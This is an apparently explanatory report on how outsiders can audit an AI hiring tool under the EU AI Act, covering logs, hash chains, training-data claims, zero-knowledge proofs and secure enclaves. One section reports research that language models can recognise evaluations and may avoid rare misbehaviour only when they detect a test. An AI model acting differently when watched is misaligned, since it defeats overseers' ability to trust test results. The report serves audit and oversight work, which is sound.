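The logistics company can't use most of these methods, because Rank only scores applications and can't answer other prompts, such as a request to pick a colour. Tarnbrook can use them, since it deals with the AI lab or reseller directly. If Tarnbrook buys access through a reseller, the company should ask which one and whether Tarnbrook has ever compared the reseller's model with the lab's own service. The comparison costs a few cents a month, so Tarnbrook has little reason not to run it.

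### Models that recognise a test

A product can be genuine and unchanged and still behave differently during a test. Volkswagen's engineers programmed their cars to recognise laboratory emissions tests, but language models can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

There is strong evidence that AI models can recognize when they are being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most advanced models can often tell when someone is evaluating them. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activations of six models distinguish tests from ordinary use, though imperfectly. It also describes an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on an advanced model's alignment because the model remarked on being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

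The evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test is more mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) distinguishes recognising a test from acting on that recognition, and cites two studies that found limited effects. In one, only five of 25 models showed a gap of more than 1% in how they complied with requests. An average effect near zero is reassuring for routine qualities such as reading a CV correctly, but less so for rare and serious misbehaviour, which a model might avoid only when it detects signs of a test.

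For Rank, the risk is probably greatest in tests that look like fairness tests. If "Jan de Vries" and "Fatima de Vries" submitted applications ten seconds apart that were identical except for the name, a model that saw both would easily detect the test, as would ordinary code written by the vendor.

Unannounced testing reduces this risk. Zhang and colleagues chose not to contact the resellers because a warning could have changed how the endpoints behaved. The logistics company could submit its test applications through its normal account over several weeks, mixed with real ones, and vary the wording within each pair. Tarnbrook would then find it hard to treat test applications differently without also affecting paying customers. This also gives some protection against switched answers, which an auditor can rarely detect from the outputs alone.

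Monitoring can reveal more than testing because it uses real applications, so there is no test for Rank to detect. The company could calculate Rank's selection rates every month for each job and group, and investigate any sudden change. It would also find problems that nobody had thought to test for, such as a new CV format that Rank can't read.

But monitoring is slow. With 200 men and 200 women applying each month, the company would need 25 months to reach 5,000 in each group, and Rank would have changed several times by then. Selection rates also don't show whether Rank rejected the right people, since the company never sees how well rejected applicants would have done the job. It could find out a little by interviewing 20 randomly chosen applicants each month, regardless of their scores. If interviewers who haven't seen the scores like the low-scoring applicants as much as the high-scoring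 ones, Rank isn't helping much to identify good applicants.

### Checking a legal duty from outside: marks on AI-generated content

Outside testing is most useful when the law requires something that anyone can find in the product's output. For example, Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of systems that generate images, audio, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable way, so that software can detect that it is artificial.

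Before the duty applied, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) tested 50 popular image generators for *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*. They made at least two pictures with each, typically one of a PhD student and one of a fictitious visit by Donald Trump to McDonald's. They then searched the files for labels in the metadata (descriptive text stored with an image), hidden watermarks, and C2PA credentials (signed records of a file's origin that follow an industry standard).

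They found that 19 of the 50 systems used machine-readable marks, including five that marked only some of their images. Eight of the ten systems from companies that used their own models had marks, compared with 11 of the other 40. Many of those 40 ran on models from a few developers, and some had apparently lost or removed the marks that the original developer's software added.

The method could miss hidden watermarks, because they are detectable only with the right detector, and some companies keep their detectors private. The researchers therefore also accepted a company's documentation as evidence of marking. This avoided unfairly failing companies whose watermarks they could not check, but a positive result could then depend on the company's own claim.

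The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. According to *Watermarking* (2026), providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, so there has been almost no time for a full check. The closest thing to one is a test in *Drowning in AI Slop*, a study of social media by Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026). On 21 September they generated 17 images and videos with ten well-known tools, and 15 contained detectable machine-readable signals. The other two, both from Luma, had only a visible watermark.

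The second study covered ten prominent tools, while the first included many obscure apps, so the results don't show that marking rose from 38% to 88% of the market. The two unmarked files may have been legal, because the grace period for existing systems was still running.

The researchers also uploaded the files to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, which labelled 36 of the 59 uploads as AI-generated. When the researchers downloaded the posts, most of the original signals had disappeared, although Google's and OpenAI's tools could still detect their own. An unmarked picture from Instagram is therefore poor evidence that the generator failed to mark it, so anyone checking a generator should take files directly from it.

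Finding a mark also doesn't prove that the provider complies, because the Act requires marking to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. *Transparency as Architecture* (2026) points out that the Act suggests techniques such as watermarks and metadata but sets no formats or measurement criteria. A voluntary code of practice, which the Commission approved in July, gives more detail on marking and testing.

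Text is harder to check than images. Anthropic announced in August 2026 that its new Claude models would watermark all their text by slightly favouring words that a secret key selects. Users complained that this would damage the writing and could identify them, and Anthropic denied both. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) sorts the claims by what it would take to settle them.

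Outsiders can confirm Anthropic's statement that the watermark adds no hidden characters. To measure any loss of quality in Claude itself, they would need matching text from the same model with and without the watermark, which only Anthropic can provide. Outsiders can't test the claim that the watermark is unable to identify users. If Anthropic gave each customer a different key, it could trace a text by finding which key matched, and the text would look no different. Confirming that it doesn't do this would require an audit of how it manages its keys.

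Nemecek and colleagues also ran a published version of the technique on two open-weight models. It affected prose no more than changing the random seed did, but it lowered one model's correctness on programming tasks by three percentage points. These results give good reason to expect little harm to Claude's prose, but they were not obtained with Anthropic's settings. The same limitation applies when a vendor supports a claim about its product by citing research on the technique it uses.

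### Benchmarks that map scores to the AI Act

Some researchers have tried to test compliance more directly by matching existing benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) to the Act's requirements. *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024) translated the Act into technical requirements for language models, collected benchmarks for them and tested 12 models. *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024), which summarises the project, reports that it included about 27 benchmarks and that none of the 12 models fully complied.

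The project was useful because it made vague requirements concrete. "Robustness", for instance, became a set of measurable tasks, such as answering correctly after a small edit to a passage reverses the right answer. The project also showed that some requirements had no suitable benchmark and others had only weak ones. Those 12 models are now out of date, but the difficulties with turning scores into a verdict remain.

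The benchmarks test a language model, while the Act's high-risk requirements apply to a system. Tarnbrook could build Rank on a model with an excellent score and then add poor instructions, an arbitrary cut-off and a screen that hides the override button. Conversely, a model that fails a test of general knowledge might be adequate for extracting dates from CVs.

The Act also sets no pass mark, and the benchmark's designers have no authority to choose one. Averaging makes compliance even harder to judge because it can hide a low score in an important area. For example, scores of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.35 average a respectable 0.76, even though the 0.35 might be for fairness.

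Benchmarks also can't test the Act's requirements on records and procedures. The summary of COMPL-AI lists no technical test for human agency, and COMPL-AI acknowledges that providers might demonstrate better compliance if they gave regulators information that isn't public. A low score can therefore understate or overstate compliance. Public benchmark questions can also end up in a model's training data, after which a high score may reflect memory.

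If a vendor advertises a product as "92% AI Act compliant", a buyer should ask for the separate results and ignore the total. These are most useful for comparing versions. If the AI lab replaces Rank's language model and the robustness score falls from 0.91 to 0.78, Tarnbrook has a good reason to repeat its own tests on real applications before customers receive the update.

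## Checking documents, logs and statements about training data

No outside test can show whether Tarnbrook reviewed Rank's risks last spring or which applications it used to train the product. An assessor has to learn these things from records, most of which Tarnbrook wrote.

A record is *complete* if nothing relevant is missing, *unaltered* if nobody has changed it since it was written, and *true* if it was accurate at that time. Suppose Tarnbrook's test register gives an impact ratio of 0.84 for September. Tarnbrook might have run the test four times and registered only the best result. Someone might have changed 0.74 to 0.84 in October, or an engineer might have typed 0.84 without running a test at all. An assessor who proves that nobody edited the register in October still doesn't know whether Tarnbrook left out other results.

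### Cross-checking the technical documentation

One way to test the documentation is to compare it with evidence that Tarnbrook produced for other reasons. In this invented file for Rank 4.2, every statement looks reasonable until the assessor does so:

| Statement in the file | Other evidence | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| The training applications date from January 2023 to June 2025 | A sample of the data contains a CV with a job that began in November 2025 | Tarnbrook used data that the file omits |
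| Rank agreed with recruiters on 88% of test applications on 14 September | The change history has a new language model on 21 September | The 88% belongs to an earlier build |
| The head of product reviews the risks every quarter | She remembers one review, before the launch | Staff don't follow the procedure |

Some of these may have innocent explanations. For instance, the applicant might have mistyped a date, so the assessor should look for more late CVs before drawing a conclusion.

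*VERA* (2026), which describes a dashboard for assessing language-model products against the AI Act, notes that documentation based on existing test suites need not record which run a test figure came from. The assessor can ask for the number of the run that produced the 88% and a list of all the runs. If the figure came from run 37 and Tarnbrook can produce only nine runs, she should ask about the other 28.

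A language model could have written the whole file, so agreement between the documents in it is weak evidence. Records that third parties hold are better, such as the cloud company's bills for computing time or the AI lab's notice of a model change. Interviewing staff before they reread the file also helps. An engineer who ran the bias tests should be able to describe one that went wrong.

### Language models that judge compliance

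Reading hundreds of pages for contradictions is slow, so several research groups have tried using language models for it. For *AIReg-Bench* (2025), Marino, Hunter and colleagues had a model write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional high-risk systems, including hiring tools. Three legal experts scored each excerpt from 1 to 5 for how likely the system was to comply with one article of the Act. Ten language models then scored the same excerpts.

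The researchers measured each model's agreement with the experts' median score on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Results ranged from 0.624 for OpenAI's o3 mini to 0.863 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came within one point of the experts on 113 of the 120 excerpts. These models are now old, and current ones may do better.

The experts agreed only moderately, at 0.651 on a related measure. One excerpt about credit scoring received scores of 1, 5 and 5. This suggests that a single expert's verdict on a document is fairly unreliable. It doesn't show that the best model was a better judge than a lawyer, because the two figures are different statistics and taking the median of three scores smooths out individual quirks.

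Some of the models were lenient. For example, o3 mini scored 54% of excerpts above the experts' median and under 2% below it. When the researchers told GPT-4o to be harsh and critical, it became less lenient but did worse on their other measures. A vendor could exploit a lenient model by rewriting its documentation until the model approved it.

The larger limitation is that the systems described in the excerpts didn't exist, so even a perfect score would only have shown that a model reads documents as lawyers do. If Tarnbrook's file described a log that Rank doesn't have, the model and the lawyers would probably all approve the file. The experts also gave the machine-written excerpts a median plausibility rating of 4 out of 5, although nobody had done the work described in them.

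Commercial and public tools have the same weakness. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 of them. Eight were questionnaires, which depend on the user's own answers. Only four of the 12 covered record-keeping. Some calculated a compliance score from the user's answers or by matching documents to the law, without testing the system. One chatbot classified a system as prohibited, then changed its answer to high-risk when the user objected.

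*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) argues that an automated checker needs complete, current and verifiable information, because it may pass a noncompliant product if a relevant fact is missing. The assessor can still use a language model for a narrower job. She can ask it to list every pair of conflicting passages in Tarnbrook's file, with page numbers, and check each pair herself.

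### What the AI Act requires in a log

A log should be harder to invent than a policy, because the software writes it while running. Under Article 12 of the AI Act as adopted in 2024, a high-risk system's log must record events that help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the product after sale and its operation in use. The article lists specific contents, such as the start and end of each use and the people who verified a match, only for remote biometric identification. The provider of a hiring tool has to work out which events are relevant.

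A useful log for Rank would contain the time, the application's number, the versions of Rank and its language model, the score, the recommendation, and whether a recruiter overrode it. Without the version numbers, an assessor couldn't connect a month of poor results to an update.

Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the deployer to each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, requires otherwise. Rank runs on Tarnbrook's servers, so Tarnbrook would hold most of the log and the logistics company would have only what it had exported. An applicant rejected in January might not learn until September that other women had similar complaints, and by then Tarnbrook could lawfully have deleted her entry. The logistics company could protect both itself and the applicant by exporting the log every month.

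### A hash chain with three entries

Whoever controls a log can usually edit it. A *hash chain* makes later edits detectable by including in each entry the cryptographic hash, or fingerprint, of the entry before it. Here are three entries from Rank's log, with invented four-character fingerprints (real ones are often 64 characters long):

| Entry | Event | Previous fingerprint | New fingerprint |
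|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:14, application 501, score 71, interview | none | a41f |
| 2 | 09:15, application 502, score 48, reject | a41f | 7c09 |
| 3 | 09:17, application 503, score 66, interview | 7c09 | e2b8 |

The software calculates each new fingerprint from the event and the previous fingerprint. Suppose applicant 502 sues, and someone at Tarnbrook lowers her score from 48 to 31 to make the rejection look more justified. The fingerprint of entry 2 changes to, say, 19d4, which doesn't match the 7c09 stored in entry 3.

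Tarnbrook could hide the mismatch by recalculating the fingerprint of entry 3 as well, for example to b650, which would make the chain consistent again. The logistics company can detect this by keeping a copy of the latest fingerprint, which Tarnbrook could send it every hour. If the company received e2b8 that morning and the log now ends in b650, someone has changed an earlier entry. The fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the applicants, so Tarnbrook has no privacy reason to withhold it.

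Suppose Rank rejects application 504 at 09:18 and never logs it. The entry for application 505 then follows entry 3 and contains e2b8, and every fingerprint matches. The chain protects only logged entries, so it doesn't reveal the omission. If Rank had originally recorded a false score of 31, the chain would preserve that too.

The company needs its own count of the applications it submitted to find the missing entry. If it submitted five, numbered 501 to 505, and the log has four entries, one is missing. Rank could also return each score with the fingerprint of its log entry as a receipt. The company would then notice an unlogged decision at once, because the score would arrive without a receipt.

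### Sampling the records

An assessor can rarely check every entry, but she can sample records by the same rule she uses for test applications. If 1% of entries are faulty, a random sample of 299 has about a 95% chance of including at least one faulty entry, which she will detect only if she can recognise the fault.

If she draws 299 entries from Tarnbrook's log and looks up the original applications, she can find false scores and invented applicants, but not applications that were left out of the log. To find those, she has to draw 299 applications from the logistics company's own inbox and look for each in the log.

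She should also choose the sample herself, after receiving the log's final fingerprint. If Tarnbrook knew beforehand which entries she would check, it could correct those and leave the rest.

Random sampling is a poor way to catch a single deliberate edit. If Tarnbrook had altered one of 10,000 entries, a sample of 299 would include it only about 3% of the time. The entries most worth altering belong to people who have complained or sued, so the assessor should check all of those entries as well as the random sample.

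### The public summary of training data

A log covers what Rank does in use, while claims about training data concern work that ended before the customer became involved, some of it at another company. Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires the AI lab that supplies Rank's language model, as the provider of a general-purpose model, to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content it trained the model on.

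The AI Office's template has three sections. The first identifies the provider and the model, the second lists the data sources (public and private data sets, web pages, user data and synthetic data), and the third covers how the provider respected copyright holders' objections and removed illegal content. The duty began on 2 August 2025 for new models, and the AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duty began have until August 2027 to comply.

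Providers were slow to comply. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) report in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* that their January 2026 search found four summaries, all from smaller developers, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. They found none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They graded each document on up to 242 points. The summary for Apertus, a Swiss public project, received an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness, while Phi-4's received a D and an F. Microsoft answered the template's section on data collected from the web by saying that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

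The same researchers suggested in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026) that the large companies were taking advantage of the year without enforcement. Consistent with that explanation, the researchers' public register, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries by December 2026, including ones from all six companies. It also listed 46 models that seemed to need a summary but had none that the lab could find.

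The newer summaries aren't very informative. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and most of Anthropic's got a C and a D+. Pleias, a far smaller French company, got an A+ for both on one of its summaries. Trade secrets may explain some of the difference, and so may the risk of lawsuits, since a detailed list of sources would help copyright holders sue.

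Even an A+ shows only that a provider filled in the template well. Maynard points out in *EU AI Act Training Transparency* that nobody audits the answers, and that providers state which kinds of source they used but not how much of each. Orr (2026) adds in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that knowing what is in a data set reveals little about why the developer chose it. The logistics company might learn that the lab used web pages, but not that a filter had removed most of the Polish ones, which could affect how well Rank reads applicants' CVs.

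The summary also covers only the lab's model. If Tarnbrook trained Rank further on job applications, the description of that data is in Tarnbrook's technical documentation, which the company has no right to see.

### Why membership inference is weak evidence

Suppose Tarnbrook promises never to train on its customers' applications, and the logistics company wants to check. Its problem is similar to that of a copyright holder who suspects that a model was trained on their book. The AI Office won't settle individual copyright disputes, and the Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* explains that the copyright holder has to prove the use in court.

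*Membership inference* is an attempt to tell from a model's behaviour whether a particular document was in its training data. A language model tends to give higher probabilities to the words of a text it was trained on. Common methods calculate how predictable a document is to the model, and some adjust for how repetitive the text is.

But a document can be predictable for other reasons. Almost any model would assign high probabilities to "I am a hard-working team player", whether or not it had seen that applicant's letter. To separate the effect of training on a document from ordinary predictability, an assessor would ideally compare the model with an identical one trained without the document. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a study of the open model OLMo 2, notes that the strength of such a comparison depends on how close the second model comes to that ideal. Outsiders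 may struggle to reproduce the exact mix of training data even when the developer has published its recipe, and they can't attempt it for a closed model.

Early results also overstated how well the methods worked. Researchers often assembled their test documents after the model's training, so the documents the model had seen could differ from the unseen ones in other ways, such as age. According to the OLMo 2 study, simple classifiers with no access to the model outperformed the best reported methods on such test sets. The classifiers must have relied on differences between the documents.

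Random choice solves this problem, but only for someone who prepares before training. The logistics company could write 100 invented sentences of the kind applicants write, pick one at random, and put it in several test applications. Months later, an auditor could measure how predictable each of the 100 sentences is to Rank's model. If the model never trained on the chosen sentence, that sentence has a one in a hundred chance of being the most predictable.

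To use membership inference, the auditor would need the model's word probabilities, which Rank doesn't show its customers. The method can sometimes support an accusation, but it can't confirm Tarnbrook's promise, because a model can train on a sentence a few times and retain no detectable trace of it.

### Proving which data a model was trained on

If behaviour is poor evidence, the alternative is to record the training. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) proposed fingerprinting the training data so that a developer couldn't later substitute a different set. It acknowledged that this shows only that the developer used the data it supplied, not that the data was suitable.

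In *proof of learning*, as *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes it, the developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training, together with the order of the data and the training settings. A verifier then repeats the training for some of these intervals and checks that the results match the saved copies. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) gave the name "proof of training data" to any procedure that lets a developer convince a verifier which data produced a model. One of the paper's methods uses the fact that models briefly overfit to data they have just seen.

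Proving that the developer used no other data is harder. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) warned that a developer could train on private data first and present the result as the starting point. A verifier therefore has to check the model's initial state too. Repeating every training interval would take as much computation as training the model again.

The newest proposal, from Liu and Sharma's *Training Witnesses* (2026), adds much less overhead than earlier ones. The system records a fingerprint of the model before and after every training step, along with a fingerprint of the data in that step, and links the records in a signed hash chain. It then reruns randomly chosen steps to check that the stated data and method produce the recorded result. For a model with about two billion parameters, the system made training at most 19% slower and used at most 11% more memory.

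The chance of catching a cheat by rerunning steps is calculated the same way as for sampling a log. If the system reran 1% of steps, a developer who inserted 299 dishonest steps would have about a 95% chance of being caught, but one who needed only ten would have about a 10% chance. Rerunning a larger share would catch more cheating but require more computation.

Liu and Sharma's method is promising for a small model like the part of Rank that Tarnbrook trains itself, but the larger version of Apertus, with 70 billion parameters, is about 35 times the size of the largest model they tested. Their fast version also relies on a disguised program that runs on the developer's own computers, and the developer must be unable to forge or copy it. They call this an engineering assumption, and a well-funded developer would have a strong reason to try to break it. Zero-knowledge proofs could reduce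 the reliance on this assumption, but Liu and Sharma think existing versions are usually too slow for training.

Some other limits would remain even with better engineering. The chain has to start before training, so one can't be created for an existing model. The verifier needs access to both the data and the model to confirm that a particular application was *not* in the training data. Fingerprints match exact text, so the search could miss a translated or reformatted CV. Even a perfect record of the training data wouldn't show that the recruiters' decisions in it were fair.

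### Witnesses inside the company

Employees may know what is missing from the records. An engineer could report that Tarnbrook ran four bias tests in September and that her manager told her to register only the best one. Checking the register's fingerprint or sampling its entries would not have uncovered this.

She could be mistaken, or angry about a missed promotion, so an assessor should look for other evidence. If her account is true, the cloud company's bills should show four bursts of computing, one for each test, and the run numbers should have a gap. Her statement is valuable partly because it gives the assessor specific records to check. The engineer is less likely to make such a statement in an interview that Tarnbrook arranges, because she knows her manager can find out who spoke.

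EU law gives her some protection. Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive covers contractors and former employees as well as current staff. The engineer needs reasonable grounds to believe her information is true, but she is still protected if it turns out to be wrong. She can use her employer's internal channel, which companies with 50 or more workers must generally provide, or go directly to a public authority.

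Her employer may not dismiss, demote or otherwise punish her for the report. If it does and she sues, the court presumes retaliation, and the employer has to prove otherwise. She can't sign these rights away in a confidentiality agreement. People who work for the AI lab can also use the AI Office's whistleblower tool, which *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) lists among the Office's new channels.

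The protection has gaps that matter for Rank. The Act's high-risk duties for Rank don't bind Tarnbrook until December 2027, so an engineer who reports a missing log today might not be reporting a breach of the Act. The directive also covers breaches that are very likely to occur, but she would have to argue that this is one. It is also unclear whether the directive protects her if she tells the logistics company privately, because a customer is neither her employer nor an authority, and the directive protects public disclosure only in limited circumstances.

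At a small vendor, an employee who makes a report may be identified whatever the law says about confidentiality. If only three engineers knew about the September tests, Tarnbrook could probably guess which one had reported them.

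## Cryptographic proofs and secure hardware

An auditor who doesn't trust Tarnbrook's records and isn't allowed to access its model can still ask Tarnbrook to prove that a particular program produced a particular result from particular data. Cryptography and secure hardware let Tarnbrook do this without showing her the program. Unlike a log or an engineer's statement, such a proof doesn't depend on the honesty of whoever supplies it.

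### Committing to a model

All the methods begin with a *commitment*. Tarnbrook combines Rank 4.2 with a secret random number and publishes a cryptographic hash of the result. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) lists two properties a commitment needs. It must be *hiding*, meaning the hash reveals nothing about the model, and *binding*, meaning Tarnbrook can't feasibly find a different model that matches the same hash.

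The random number protects secrets that are easy to guess. If Tarnbrook hashed only Rank's cut-off score, a competitor could hash every number from 0 to 100 and see which one matched.

Tarnbrook also decides what the hash covers. If the hash covers only the language model, Tarnbrook can still change the instructions to the model, the filter that removes names, or the cut-off for an interview without changing the hash. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) describes an auditing framework in which the hash covers the model's parameters, the exact computation and any tables the computation uses. A change to any of them invalidates all earlier proofs. An auditor of Rank would want the hash to cover the instructions, the filter and the cut-off too.

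### A zero-knowledge proof of one audit result

A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose the auditor wants to establish Rank's impact ratio for women:

1. Tarnbrook publishes its commitment to Rank 4.2.
2. The auditor chooses 2,000 test applications, publishes a hash of the set and sends the applications to Tarnbrook.
3. Tarnbrook runs the committed model on all of them, counts how many men and women it selects, and gets a ratio of 0.85.
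4. Tarnbrook's software produces a proof, which is a file, that this computation gives 0.85.
5. The auditor's software checks the file against the two hashes and the figure of 0.85.

Tarnbrook has to commit to a model before it sees the 2,000 applications. Otherwise it could train a model to do well on those applications and commit to that one. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* describes a certification workflow in which the provider sees the data first.

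Proof systems use polynomials to let the auditor confirm billions of calculations without repeating them. Tarnbrook's software breaks the computation into additions and multiplications of whole numbers, looks up anything more complicated in a fixed table, and encodes all the intermediate results in polynomials. If every step is correct, these polynomials satisfy a known equation everywhere. An error in any step makes the two sides of the equation different polynomials, which can agree at no more than *d* points, where *d* is their degree.

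The auditor therefore needs to check the equation only at a random point. If the degree is one billion and there are 2¹²⁴ points to choose from, the chance that a false equation holds at that point is at most:

10⁹ ÷ 2¹²⁴ ≈ 1 in 2 × 10²⁸

Tarnbrook has to commit to the polynomials before it learns the point, so it can't adjust them to fit. It also mixes in random numbers so that the few values the auditor sees reveal nothing about the model. Most systems derive the point from a hash of Tarnbrook's commitments, so nobody has to be online to choose it and the auditor can check the file months later.

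The proof also prevents the vendor from switching answers during an audit. The auditor checks the proof against the hash of her own applications, so a result computed from any other applications would fail the check.

Scaramuzza and colleagues tested their framework on small models, using a bank's credit scores as the example. Each proof showed that a committed model had produced one particular answer from an approved input. For a 110-parameter model that predicts income, generating the proof took 0.4 or 0.6 seconds, depending on the software, and the proof was 21 or 33 kilobytes. For a credit model with 7,800 parameters, it took 0.7 seconds and the proof was also 21 kilobytes. The auditor could check each proof in about a third of a second or less.

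They also proved answers from five image classifiers with 0.4 to 3.5 million parameters, each in just under eight seconds. The time hardly varied because the software padded all five computations to the same size, so it is a poor guide to larger models. The income model gives a better measure of the slowdown. It normally answers in about five millionths of a second, and proving that answer took roughly 85,000 or 130,000 times as long, depending on the software.

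The researchers left proofs of fairness to future work. An auditor could instead ask for one proof per application and calculate the impact ratio herself. With the income model, 2,000 proofs would take about 20 minutes.

### Proofs for large language models

Rank runs on a language model with billions of parameters, and the time needed to generate proofs for such models has fallen quickly. Song (2026) reports in *FlashProve-Next* that zkLLM, a 2024 system, took 803 seconds to prove an answer from a model with 13 billion parameters.

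The largest model for which anyone has reported a proof appears to be Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, with about 400 billion parameters. The proof came from FlashProve, a system that Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced in November. FlashProve keeps the model's parameters secret and produces a proof of about 19 megabytes. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (2026) that a customer can check the proof in about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) from the same model and another 17.7 hours to check them, though on different hardware.

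Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times ordinary use. By default, a FlashProve proof covers only one token of the reply. This severely limits its use for a chatbot, but one token might be enough for Rank if its model answers with a single number. Anthropic's tests used 1,024 tokens of text at a time, which a long CV could exceed.

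The lowest published price for proving a whole answer seems to be from *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which proved 4,096 tokens through a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on a single graphics card, for 6.4 cents. If each application took that many tokens, auditing 2,000 of them would cost $128 and occupy the card for about 51 hours, and proving all 900,000 applications that Rank scores in a month would cost $57,600. One-off audits are therefore already affordable, but proving every answer would be a large expense for a small vendor.

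But Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's parameters, and Rank would produce that many in less than a day at 900,000 applications a month. Sable is meant for open-weight models, where such a leak doesn't matter.

Both systems' proofs cover a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers, whereas companies normally run models using decimals, which give slightly different results on different machines. On a standard set of texts, Sable's version of the 32-billion-parameter model gave the same most likely next token as the original 86.3% of the time. Tarnbrook would have to sell the whole-number version, or the proof would describe a slightly different product from the one it sells. The difference could decide whether an applicant near the cut-off gets an interview.

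### An audit inside a secure enclave

A *secure enclave* is a hardware-protected part of a processor that runs a program out of reach of the computer's owner. The chip can sign a statement identifying the program, and outsiders can check the signature with the chip maker's public key.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use an enclave to test a model that the auditor can't see with questions that the vendor can't see:

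1. The enclave starts a published program and creates an encryption key. The chip signs a statement that identifies both.
2. The auditor and the vendor check the signature. The auditor then sends the enclave her test code and test data, and the vendor sends the model, all encrypted so that only the enclave can read them.
3. The enclave calculates a hash of each of the three and runs the test.
4. The chip signs a statement that binds the three hashes to the result, and the enclave publishes it in a public log.

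For Rank, the signed statement would confirm that this model, tested with this code on these applications, had an impact ratio of 0.85. Tarnbrook would never see the applications, so it couldn't prepare for them, and the auditor could use them again next year. With a zero-knowledge proof, Tarnbrook needs the applications to do the computation, so the auditor needs new ones for every audit.

The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, and the researchers tested it on three benchmarks of 500 questions each. The enclave processed 1.84 tokens per second and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. A graphics processor (GPU) running the uncompressed model processed 202 tokens per second and cost $0.12 per 100,000. By these figures, the enclave cost about 48 times as much per token. Schnabl and colleagues give a ratio of 21.7, but that compares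 the GPU with an ordinary processor without an enclave.

Most of the overhead came from running without a GPU. The enclave added only about 100% compared with the same kind of processor without one. GPUs with built-in enclave support now avoid most of this overhead. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports an overhead of under 7% for an 8-billion-parameter model and almost none for one with 70 billion. Song cites a slowdown of 2.9% on a busy GPU and 15.4% on one that handles a single request at a time.

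### Who has to be trusted

An enclave's signature is only as trustworthy as the chip that produces it. In 2025, several research teams published physical attacks that broke the protections of widely used enclaves. Intel and AMD, which make the chips, replied that these products are not designed to prevent attacks by someone with physical access to the machine.

This answer may satisfy a hospital that rents an enclave from a large cloud company and worries about hackers. It is less reassuring in an audit, because the party with a reason to cheat may own the machine. If Tarnbrook ran the enclave in its own server room, it would have the physical access that the makers exclude, and with a stolen signing key it could sign any result. The auditor should therefore insist on a data centre that Tarnbrook doesn't control. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes recent work on adding evidence that the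 chip is a specific registered machine in a secured data centre.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the audit on enclaves from several manufacturers, so that readers can choose whose signature to trust. This makes a false result harder to produce but a leak more likely, because one broken enclave can expose the model and the test data.

| | Zero-knowledge proof | Secure enclave |
|---|---|---|
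| What the auditor must trust | The mathematics and the software that checks the proof | The chip maker, and whoever can physically reach the machine |
| Added cost | 70 to 95 times ordinary use for FlashProve | About 3% to 15% on a recent GPU; 48 times for Schnabl and colleagues' prototype |
| Model size reached | About 400 billion parameters | At least 70 billion parameters |
| Can the test data stay secret from the vendor? | No | Yes |
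| Maturity | Research prototypes | Commercial cloud services |

For a vendor of hiring software, the enclave is currently more practical, as long as someone else hosts it. A zero-knowledge proof makes more sense when the stakes justify the cost, or when the parties can't agree on a chip maker or a host.

### Verifying single answers

The proved ratio of 0.85 applies only to the committed model. Tarnbrook could keep proving things about that model while serving customers with a cheaper one, a problem that Scaramuzza and colleagues call the "deployment integrity gap". To close the gap, Tarnbrook must provide evidence for each answer that the committed model produced it.

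An enclave can supply this evidence with little overhead. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the enclave that serves customers fetches the signed audit result from the public log and loads a model only if its hash matches the one in the result. It then signs each answer together with the customer's input, the model's hash and the audit result. The logistics company could keep the signature with each score and show it to an authority if an applicant complained. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) reduces the overhead by hashing the model once, when the enclave starts, and signing answers in batches.

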